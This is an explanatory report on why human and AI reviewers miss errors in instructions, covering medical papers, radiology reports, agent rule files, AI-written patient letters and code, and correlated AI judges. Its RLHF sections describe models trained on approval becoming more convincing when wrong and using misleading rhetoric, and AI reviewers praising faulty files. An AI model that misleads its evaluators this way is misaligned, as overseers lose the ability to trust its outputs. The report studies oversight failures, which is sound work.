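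The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training made little difference. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of deciding which patients get which treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't. So as many as four in ten of those who rejected a paper did so without mentioning the most commonly found error. The counts may somewhat understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found one fatal problem has little reason to list eight more.

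These were mostly errors that take training in research methods to recognise. In at least one test, people did far worse with plain contradictions, which might seem easier to spot. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) gave 260 readers a published heart study that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. Half of the readers were medical students, and the rest included trainee doctors, scientists and professors. Cole and colleagues told them to check the tables and figures for discrepancies, with no time limit.

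The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. Some of the errors could be detected by subtraction alone. In one table, a measure of oxygen use fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table listed the change as −29.3. Others were impossible percentages that the GRIM test can detect, such as 18.1% of a group of 200 patients. Even the most frequently noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart-failure class of −24.8, on a scale from one to four.

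The chemotherapy nurses found 80 to 90% of some mismatches, while Cole's readers found 5%, because the nurses had a form that showed them which two numbers to compare. Cole's readers had pages of figures, and many of the errors became visible only after a calculation. When Cole and colleagues questioned them afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Many had instead read the results for possible conclusions or compared the two groups of patients. A reviewer told to "check this for contradictions" may well drift into other kinds of reading too.

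The experiment also illustrates the problem with natural errors. Cole and colleagues had studied the paper at length and knew of 37 discrepancies before they began, but their readers found two more. There may be others still undiscovered, which would make the true detection rate even lower than 5%.

### Radiology reports read by people and models

*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human readers with two AI models on the same 200 reports. Of these, 100 had no errors. The other 100 contained 120 real errors that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, had made in routine work and later corrected. Four of the readers were radiologists, two were doctors from other specialties and two were not doctors. The two models had done best among eight tested in an earlier round.

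The table gives the share of each kind of error that readers found, with the lowest and highest individual scores where there was more than one reader.

| Kind of error | Number | Radiologists | Other doctors | Non-doctors | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something left out | 32 | 56–88% | 56–69% | 6–31% | 78% | 72% |
| Something added | 19 | 53–89% | 47–63% | 32% | 53% | 63% |
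| Wrong meaning | 27 | 70–89% | 56–67% | 41–56% | 93% | 74% |
| Wrong location | 29 | 79–97% | 86–90% | 24–72% | 97% | 97% |
| Other | 13 | 62–77% | 46–54% | 46–54% | 92% | 100% |
| All errors | 120 | 76–82% | 65–67% | 30–46% | 83% | 80% |

The four radiologists had similar overall detection rates, but the two senior ones differed in which errors they caught. One found 81% of the omissions and 53% of the additions, while the other found 66% and 89%. The sample is small, and another batch of reports might reverse these results. Still, a hospital choosing two people to check the same report would learn more from these separate rates than from the totals of 76% and 80%.

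The groups also differed in how often they marked sound reports as wrong. Senior radiologists marked none and junior ones marked 1%, compared with 3% for DeepSeek-R1, 4% for Claude, 13% for the other doctors and 17% for the non-doctors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports contain one error each and these rates apply. The non-doctors, who found 38% of errors on average, would flag 19 flawed reports and about 162 sound ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right. DeepSeek-R1 would flag about 42 flawed reports and 28 or 29 sound ones. About four in ten of its flags would be wrong despite its low false-alarm rate, because sound reports far outnumber flawed ones.

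Zhou and colleagues excluded reports whose errors could be confirmed only by rechecking the images, along with corrected misdiagnoses and disputed cases. That makes sense for a test of text checking, but it removes reports that read well but describe the wrong disease. A reader could recognise even the omissions in the table from the text. The radiologists' 80% is therefore a rate for proofreading with medical knowledge, and their rate for judging a diagnosis could be very different.

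The models' scores may also be too high. While preparing the answer key, the team used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to search for errors that the first annotator had missed. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but an error that both the annotators and DeepSeek-R1 overlooked would be missing from the key, and DeepSeek-R1 would lose no points for overlooking it again. DeepSeek-R1 found 94% of 148 errors that the researchers planted in English reports, compared with 83% of the natural errors in Chinese reports. Planted errors may be easier to find, although the difference in language makes it hard to be sure. Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better.

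### Comments on rule files for software agents

None of these tests involved instructions that a machine carries out, but Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied such instructions in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*. Many software projects now contain files, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that specify which commands an AI agent should run, which conventions it should follow and which files it should leave alone. An error in such a file can affect everything the agent does in the project. One file that the paper cites contained an instruction to build the software with a version of the Go programming language that didn't yet exist.

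Automatic tests for code can serve as an *oracle*, a test that settles whether an output is correct. A rule in ordinary English has no such test, so a project depends on somebody reading it. To find out whether anybody does, Yang and colleagues collected 2,870 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can comment on before a project accepts them, from 2,246 fairly popular projects on GitHub. Each pull request changed at least one instruction file and had at least one comment from an account other than the author's.

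About a third of the changes (963) were explicitly marked as written by AI or with its help. The real share is probably higher, since people don't always disclose that they used AI. In 69% of cases, the instruction file was changed alongside other files, most often code, so reviewers had to divide their attention.

Only 792 of the 2,870 changes, or 27.6%, received a substantive comment on the instruction file. In 721 cases, nobody but the author really reviewed the change, and the only comments were, for example, automatic messages that a review had failed. In another 949, reviewers commented on the rest of the change and ignored the instruction file. In the remaining 408, somebody responded to the file without evaluating it. Even pointing out a spelling mistake counted as substantive, so someone can have asked what the agent would do if it followed the rules in far fewer than 27.6% of the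 changes.

Some comments from both human and AI reviewers gave no specific feedback. Bare approvals such as "looks good to me" made up 18.9% of human comments, while 39.5% of AI comments were file-by-file summaries that gave no opinion on the change. A busy maintainer could easily mistake such a summary for a review.

Yang and colleagues sorted the comments that raised a concern into 16 kinds, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They developed the list from about 300 of the pull requests and then applied it to the rest, with two people coding nearly all of them. The percentages below are shares of all comments from each type of reviewer, human or AI, including the empty ones.

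| Group | Concern | What the reviewer questions | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Formatting | Are the spelling, grammar and layout right? | 2.8% | 19.0% |
| Correctness | Executability | Will the command, path or link work as written? | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Correctness | Consistency | Does it clash with another rule, a named project file or its own example? | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Correctness | Factual accuracy | Is a stated fact about the project or its tools true? | 7.8% | 2.5% |
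| Correctness | Outdated content | Was this once right but no longer? | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| Correctness | Fabricated content | Did this file, command or practice ever exist here? | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Coverage | Conciseness | Does it repeat something or take too many words? | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Coverage | Specificity | Is it precise enough for an agent to act on? | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Coverage | Completeness | Is a rule, command, prerequisite or example missing? | 24.6% | 5.4% |
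| Efficacy | Discoverability | Will the agent's software find and load it? | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Efficacy | Wrong mechanism | Should an automatic check do this instead? | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Efficacy | Security | Could it expose secrets or allow unsafe actions? | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Warrant | Placement | Does it belong in a different file? | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Warrant | Audience | Is it really meant for a person? | 1.2% | 0.3% |
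| Warrant | Triviality | Does it do anything useful? | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Warrant | Overreach | Should this rule exist at all? | 3.9% | 0.2% |

AI reviewers mostly raised concerns that a consistency check, a cross-check or a test run could settle. Human reviewers mostly asked for missing content, and also questioned whether a rule was true, useful or wanted. In one project, a person objected that the instructions mentioned a "public" directory that the project didn't have. They guessed that the AI had picked it up from the project's separate advice on secure installation. The sentence would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know the project.

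The table shows what reviewers chose to write about, not what they can detect. If people asked for missing content in a quarter of their comments, they may have caught nearly all of the gaps or only a few. Yang and colleagues had no list of what was missing, so they couldn't tell which. The same problem affects another of their findings. Of 139 pull requests that had an AI-written instruction file and were reviewed by both a person and an AI, 109 (78%) had at least one concern that the person raised and the AI missed. The paper doesn't report how often the person missed a concern that the AI raised.

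### Whether AI reviewers raise the same concerns as people

AI reviewers on GitHub may not have been told to look for deeper problems. To test what AI reviewers could find, Yang and colleagues took the concerns that humans had raised and removed 25 mistaken ones. They could reconstruct 446 of the pull requests as they stood at the time of review, with 1,912 concerns between them. They ran three AI reviewers on each pull request: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reviewers had access to the whole project but not to the web.

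OpenCode recovered 75 of the 1,912 human concerns (3.9%), Claude Code 62 (3.2%) and Codex 25 (1.3%). Together they recovered 132, or 6.9%. Codex scored low partly because it often wrote very little, with about a third of its reviews under 600 characters.

The answer key contains only what the human reviewers happened to mention, so these rates don't measure how many errors the AI reviewers detected. An AI reviewer that found a serious problem nobody else had noticed would get no credit. The two human judges who compared each AI review with the key also applied a strict standard, counting a concern as recovered only if they could quote a passage that raised the same point in the same direction.

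It is hard to say how bad 3.9% is without knowing how often one human reviewer repeats another's concerns, and the study lacks a second group of people for that comparison. There are many reasonable things to say about a new file of rules, so two experienced maintainers might well pick different ones. The three AI reviewers had only three recovered concerns in common, which is roughly what one would expect if each was choosing a few points from a long list. Yang and colleagues mention a benchmark for reviewing ordinary code on which single AI tools recover 20 to 32%. That suggests instruction files are harder for these tools, though the two tests may not match comments in the same way.

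The results also give only mixed support to the paper's claim that AI reviewers specifically miss concerns that require judgment. None of the three AI reviewers recovered any of the 38 concerns about fabricated content, and together they recovered one of the 146 about trivial rules. But OpenCode recovered two of 76 concerns about formatting (2.6%), compared with 27 of 648 about missing content (4.2%) and five of 98 about rules that shouldn't exist (5.1%). If the AI reviewers had trouble only with judgment, they should have found formatting concerns easy to catch. They rarely raised the same concerns as the human reviewers on any subject.

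Many of the concerns that the AI reviewers missed mattered to the projects. Where the outcome was known, authors had acted on 71% of the concerns that humans raised and all three AI reviewers missed, and on 55% of those that at least one AI reviewer also raised. Yang and colleagues had used the author's response as one sign that a concern was valid. This raises both figures but doesn't explain the difference between them.

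Sometimes an AI reviewer praised the error. One instruction file referred to an old "services" directory that didn't exist. A person had objected to the reference, but OpenCode's review listed the description of the folders among the file's strengths. A maintainer who read that review would have trusted the file more.

In a less clear example from the paper, a person had confirmed that a file correctly called Java 21 the current version with long-term support. Codex and Claude Code both said the current version was Java 25, which Yang and colleagues describe as an invention. But Java 25 was released with long-term support in September 2025, so the models may have applied a later fact to an older file. If so, their answer was wrong at the time of the review but would have been right a few months later.

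Companies have released stronger models since these tests, and Yang and colleagues ran each reviewer only once. Repeating the tests with current models would be informative, especially with planted errors and sound files, so that researchers could measure human reviewers by the same standard.

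## Why plausible but harmful instructions pass review

Even a reviewer with a clear form and plenty of time can approve a dangerous instruction. The hardest kind to stop is a *plausible but harmful instruction*, which reads well and is internally consistent but harms whoever follows it. One example is the bean recipe that consistently gives a boiling time of three hours. Such instructions pass review partly because of how developers train models and partly because of how people read. At least two of the causes, the rarity of errors and the similarity between checkers, may become bigger problems as models improve.

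### Good writing around a wrong treatment

Readers treat good writing as a sign of knowledge. This is reasonable with human authors, because people who don't know a subject usually write about it vaguely or clumsily. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, so their fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

A study of letters to cancer patients shows that text can seem plausible and still be harmful. A molecular tumor board is a group of specialists who recommend treatment based on the genetic changes in a patient's tumor. Its reports are too technical for most patients, so Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had eight openly available models rewrite them in plain German for *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*. They compared two prompts. One gave the model the board's report and short instructions for each section. The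 other also included examples written by an expert to show the right tone and level of detail.

The examples brought all eight models' letters closer to those written by an oncologist. For the highest-scoring model, Llama 3.3 70B, the median score for shared words rose from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match. Seven cancer specialists then checked that model's letters for 25 patients, without knowing which prompt had produced which letter. They found critical errors, meaning ones that could harm the patient, in 5 of the 25 letters produced with the plain prompt and 10 of the 25 produced with the examples.

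The difference of five letters wasn't statistically significant and could be chance, but the specialists' notes suggest a cause. Eighteen of their notes on critical errors, across six letters, concerned material the model had copied from the examples. In one case, the board had recommended assessing the patient for a trial aimed at their mutation. The letter left out the trial and instead recommended olaparib, a drug that appeared in the example but nowhere in the patient's report.

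A proofreader would have had no reason to question the olaparib recommendation. The most common type of error in the letters also changed, from language mistakes with the plain prompt (40 of 108 errors) to factual errors with the examples (69 of 145). Pakull and colleagues point out that factual errors call for a cross-check, so cross-checking mattered more for the better-sounding letters than for the clumsier ones.

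Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, makes a similar argument about software. When a programmer makes a mistake because they are tired or misread a specification, a colleague who thinks about the problem differently can often spot the fault. A language model builds code from likely continuations, so its faulty code tends to look like correct code. Spinellis also notes that programmers who write a change themselves will probably fail unless they understand the surrounding code. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed its automatic tests can approve it without that understanding, sincerely but wrongly believing they have it.

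Spinellis's essay contains no measurements, but a later experiment fits it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 10 of 36 of these defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their earlier results. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

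Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but one group had only seven people and the other had six.

### What selection by approval leaves behind

Developers often train models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to score well with the second. If the raters can't see a certain kind of error, this training doesn't penalize it.

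Suppose a model writes 1,000 instructions, of which 900 are sound, 60 have visible faults, and 40 have hidden faults. The reviewer approves every sound instruction and catches 90% of the visible faults but only 10% of the hidden ones. In each round of training, each type becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate. The figures are invented, and the table rounds them.

| Stage | Sound | Visible faults | Hidden faults | Share of harmful instructions the reviewer finds |
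|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 900 | 60 | 40 | 58% |
| After one round | 955 | 6 | 38 | 21% |
| After two rounds | 965 | 1 | 35 | 11% |

The training reduces the number of harmful instructions from 100 to about 35, but nearly all of those 35 are undetectable to this reviewer. The reviewer's rejections fall from 58 per thousand to 4, so anyone who judges progress by rejections will think the model has improved far more than it has.

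The result is worse if reviewers prefer something about the faulty instructions. Suppose the reviewer also rejects 20% of the sound instructions, perhaps because they contain more warnings and exceptions, and everything else stays the same. The hidden faults then increase from 40 to 47 after one round, 53 after two and about 60 after three. The total number of harmful instructions drops from 100 to 55 at first, then starts to rise.

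Selection by approval can also happen without training the model. For example, an office might ask a chatbot for five versions of a work plan and keep the one its manager likes best, or a team might rewrite its prompt until reviewers stop complaining.

### An experiment on approval, and a dispute about it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models were small and are now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program. They could consult the text or run their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model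 before or after RLHF.

The table gives the share of wrong outputs that reviewers judged to be correct.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a text | Predicted preferences of general chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

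Training hardly changed the models' accuracy, so it had mostly made wrong outputs more convincing. Before training, the model sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which a consistency check would catch. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more often consistent. Similarly, before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote, but afterwards some passed all of the reviewer's three to five tests.

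Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the texts very short. By their estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the texts, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

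Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three training runs with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout the original run. When they kept the newer model but removed the information again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the part with human reviewers.

Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They said that several popular training tools shorten texts, and that the team had withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long article either.

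The critics seem right that the experiment doesn't show what ordinary RLHF does. But the two sets of results together are still relevant to people who review instructions, because training made the model more accurate only when the judge could check the facts. A hospital that tried to improve its discharge sheets by counting how many a busy nurse approved at a glance would be closer to the original experiment, where the judge couldn't check them.

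*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and on one set of tasks it made empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and misleading uses of true statements more common.

### Suggestions that come from a machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. People may also go along with a colleague who is wrong, so an experiment has to present the same suggestion from different sources to separate automation bias from the effect of the suggestion itself.

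*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were correct. The work had either four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh (the fair mark was 8), or only one, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2). The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI system had given the 5, and asked what mark the teacher would give.

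When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were on average 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points from it if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.30 points, or 22%. When the 5 was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

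Teachers deferred more to the AI only when it was strict. Their follow-up answers suggest they took strictness as a sign of competence, although the researchers asked those questions after the marking. If the same happens with instructions, a reviewer may question an AI-written sheet that seems too relaxed but pass one that needlessly tells a patient to stop a medicine "to be safe". This is a guess, because nobody in the experiment reviewed instructions.

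The AI label also made less difference than the study's title suggests. The suggested mark was three points off, and although the teachers had the answers in front of them, their own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, whoever had supposedly suggested the mark. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of this gap may reflect disagreement about what the work deserved. But it is possible that a wrong draft causes most of the error whatever its source, and that the AI label adds a little more.

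*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's suggestions did much better on the 46 questions it had got right, but no better on the 76 it had got wrong. This kind of help is least useful when a reviewer needs to catch the model's mistakes.

People sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Warnings can make people more alert to AI errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who were told about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't told.

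### Why people miss more when errors are rare

A reviewer who has just read 200 sound discharge sheets will probably expect the next one to be sound as well. This expectation is reasonable, but it makes the reviewer more likely to pass a harmful sheet.

Suppose an odd phrase appears in 60% of harmful instruction sheets and 10% of sound ones. If half of all sheets are harmful, a sheet with this phrase has an 86% chance of being harmful. If one in ten is harmful, the chance is 40%, and if one in a hundred is, the chance is about 6%. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore reject the sheet in the first case and pass it in the other two.

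When missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm, a reviewer should hold back some sheets that are probably safe, even though this means being wrong more often. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the reviewer should hold back any sheet with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful, which includes all three cases. People seem to find it hard to lower their threshold that far.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and they missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more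 common. The students knew the proportions in advance and weren't doctors, so the exact figure doesn't carry over to hospital staff. But earlier research has found the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening.

The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues may have become less careful even faster. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could change a lot in a larger study.

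Organizations can make errors seem less rare. Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on an app where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels, but the researchers mixed in practice images with known answers and told people how they had done on those. When 50% of the practice images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels, though they probably also raised more false alarms. A clinic could do something similar by adding sheets with planted errors to a reviewer's pile, if it could reliably remove them before they reached a patient.

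Better models make errors rarer, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them. Better models can still make patients safer. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70% to 40%. The *escape rate*, which is the share of reviewed instructions released with an error, falls from 3% to 1.2%. It would be only 2% even if the reviewer caught nothing. The greater danger is that people will credit the reviewer with the low error rate and start using the model for instructions where a mistake does far more harm.

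### Mistakes that reviewers don't expect

Reviewers learn where to look from the mistakes people make. Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that human mistakes tend to cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge and become more common when the person is tired. People also often say so when they don't know enough about a subject. Many safeguards depend on such patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate dealers because people make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes are spread more evenly across easy and hard subjects, and that a model sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

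Checking only the difficult parts of a text and skimming the rest, a common way to save time, is less reliable when a model wrote the text. A doctor who correctly adjusts the dose of an unusual drug for a patient with kidney disease almost certainly knows how often to take paracetamol. We can be less sure that a model that gets the difficult dose right will also get the easy one right. Suppose one of the ten items on a sheet is wrong, and a reviewer checks only the three hardest. If the mistake is always among those three, the reviewer will check the item containing it every time. If it is equally likely to be in any of the ten, the reviewer will check that item 30% of the time.

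Models have changed a great deal since Schneier and Sanders wrote their essay in January 2025. One of their examples is that a model might claim cabbages eat goats. Current models seldom make mistakes that absurd, and a reviewer would catch one immediately. Schneier and Sanders also concede that some AI mistakes resemble human ones. The olaparib letter may be an example, since a tired doctor using an old letter as a template could also leave in another patient's drug.

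Familiar mistakes pose a different problem because people forgive them. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI system meant to detect people. In scenes with two to four people, the average rating was 94.3 when the system performed perfectly. It fell to 50.8 when the system missed someone for no obvious reason, but only to 72.6 when the miss seemed understandable, even though a train is equally dangerous to the missed person in both cases.

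### Second checkers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer seems the obvious remedy for all of this. If two reviewers each find 60% of harmful instructions and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If they always miss the same ones, 40% still get through and the second review has achieved nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

(1 − d)² + φd(1 − d)

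where d is the detection rate of each reviewer and φ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.39, both miss about 25%.

That correlation is a realistic one for AI checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Over 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

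k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The judges' errors were correlated, so nine judges gave about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because with this correlation no number of judges could match more than about 2.6 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all have been wrong together.

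People disagree about many of Kohli's sentences, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Legal questions leave less room for opinion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have known which one.

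Choosing a checker from another developer may help a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are more accurate, so shared errors may become more common as models improve. Models from different developers can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from separate families, Gemma and Qwen.

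AI checkers, like human reviewers, may be swayed by good writing. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a study in which three leading AI systems marked more than 750 student essays. The systems matched the human grade only about half the time and tended to reward style over substance. A checker with that tendency might well have preferred the tumor board letters with the critical errors.

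Human reviewers can also share blind spots, most simply by checking against the same faulty order, or share a bias. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells were rare, the majority verdict of seven students missed even more of them than one student did. If three people are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At less extreme proportions, where students were usually right, the majority did better than one student.

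People may not account for this overlap when they combine opinions. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent. Someone who does this will be too confident whenever the two agree, because they may be counting the same evidence twice.

Second checks can still be worthwhile. In the children's hospital trial, a separate check by a second nurse raised the share of planted errors caught from 66% to 78%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, the pair should have caught about 89%, so the second check gave roughly half the improvement expected from independent checks.

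In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a similar result for AI reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other developer's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may have been the better reviewer. The study is small, and some of its records are incomplete.

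A second reviewer is likely to help most when they have information the first reviewer lacked, such as the USDA canning guide when reviewing the bean recipe.

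## Missing steps and missing warnings

A reviewer who reads "take two tablets" can check whether the number is right. But if the instructions omit a necessary warning about alcohol, no sentence prompts the reviewer to check for it, and every line on the page may be true. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to already know that the warning belongs there or work it out from what the medicine does.

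*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used for marking. A reviewer can challenge a wrong answer in the key because it is written down, but finding a missing right answer means making the list again, which was the hard part. When language models reviewed keys with planted errors, they caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Much of that gap arose because the models also flagged errors in correct keys. After subtracting those false alarms, detection was 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance.

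Review can also create omissions. Suppose the bean recipe claims that 11 pounds of pressure is enough at any altitude, and an unsure reviewer deletes the claim. A cook in Denver will still use 11 pounds, and the next reviewer won't see a false claim to correct.

### Whether a reviewer has to redo the work

A lawyer reviewing a court filing drafted with AI can look up a suspicious citation in a legal database, but nothing in the filing points to a controlling authority (a decision the court must follow) that the draft missed. Williams (2026), who works for the New York courts, argues in *From Process to Evidence* that the lawyer can find the missing authority only by redoing the research the tool was meant to do, so reviewing the output can't fulfil the lawyer's duty even in principle. A New York judge has named the neglect of controlling appellate decisions as a major problem with AI-generated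 filings.

Reviewers can detect some missing steps because later steps often depend on them. A recipe might include draining the soaked beans but not soaking them, or a repair guide might end with refitting a cover that no earlier step removed. A work plan might cover what to do if a test succeeds but not if it fails. A consistency check can find all of these omissions. Trying the instructions can also expose a missing step, as it did for the children in Markman's card-game study.

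Missing warnings and conditions are harder to find than missing steps because usually nothing later depends on them. A cook in Denver can complete every step of a recipe that omits altitude adjustments without getting stuck.

Reviewers can also use a record of what is required to find omissions without redoing the work. If a hospital requires a follow-up date and a list of warning signs on every discharge sheet, a clerk can spot a sheet without them, but won't notice that a list has four signs and needed five. Some reviewers already know what should be there. A lawyer who argues the same kind of case every month will notice at once that the leading decision is missing, because she did that research years ago.

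Williams's argument is much stronger as a claim about proving that nothing is missing. A lawyer can show that a filing is incomplete by finding one missing authority, but showing that it is complete requires a full list of the authorities that belong in it, and the lawyer has to do the research to compile that list.

Williams writes that lawyers who find verification too burdensome can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts they can verify, redo everything, or verify what they can and accept the remaining risk when they sign. Reviewers of everyday instructions probably accept the remaining risk most of the time, without noticing that they have made a choice.

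### Clinical notes with one fact removed

The most detailed measurements of this problem come from tests of AI systems that check other AI systems. Many clinics use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. A common automatic check is an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice missing information. Fox works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The team has released its test notes, prompts and results for others to check.

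The team needed complete notes to start from, but the ones doctors had written were incomplete. AI models audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found that all of them differed in some important way from their transcripts. The team therefore had models extract the facts from each transcript and repair the notes to match, then made flawed copies with one planted error each. This produced 500 pairs of notes, 298 with a fact removed from the flawed copy and 202 with something added or altered. The consultations were acted, simulated or invented, so no real patients were involved.

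Even removing a fact was difficult, because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally.

Fox and colleagues built eight simple judges by varying three things: whether the judge looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They then measured how often each judge rated a flawed note below the version without the error, counting a tie as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

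A clinic has only one version of each note, so a judge there has no second version to compare it with. The judge that did best on the paired omissions flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, little better than flagging at random. Two of the yes-or-no judges flagged more than 40% of notes with an omission, but also about a third of complete notes.

Changing the judge's prompt helped a little. Composo's own judge had an instruction not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting it didn't help, but when the team also told the judge to report important omissions, it flagged 25.6% of the notes with such an omission, up from 13.1%. The share of complete notes it flagged stayed at 12.1%.

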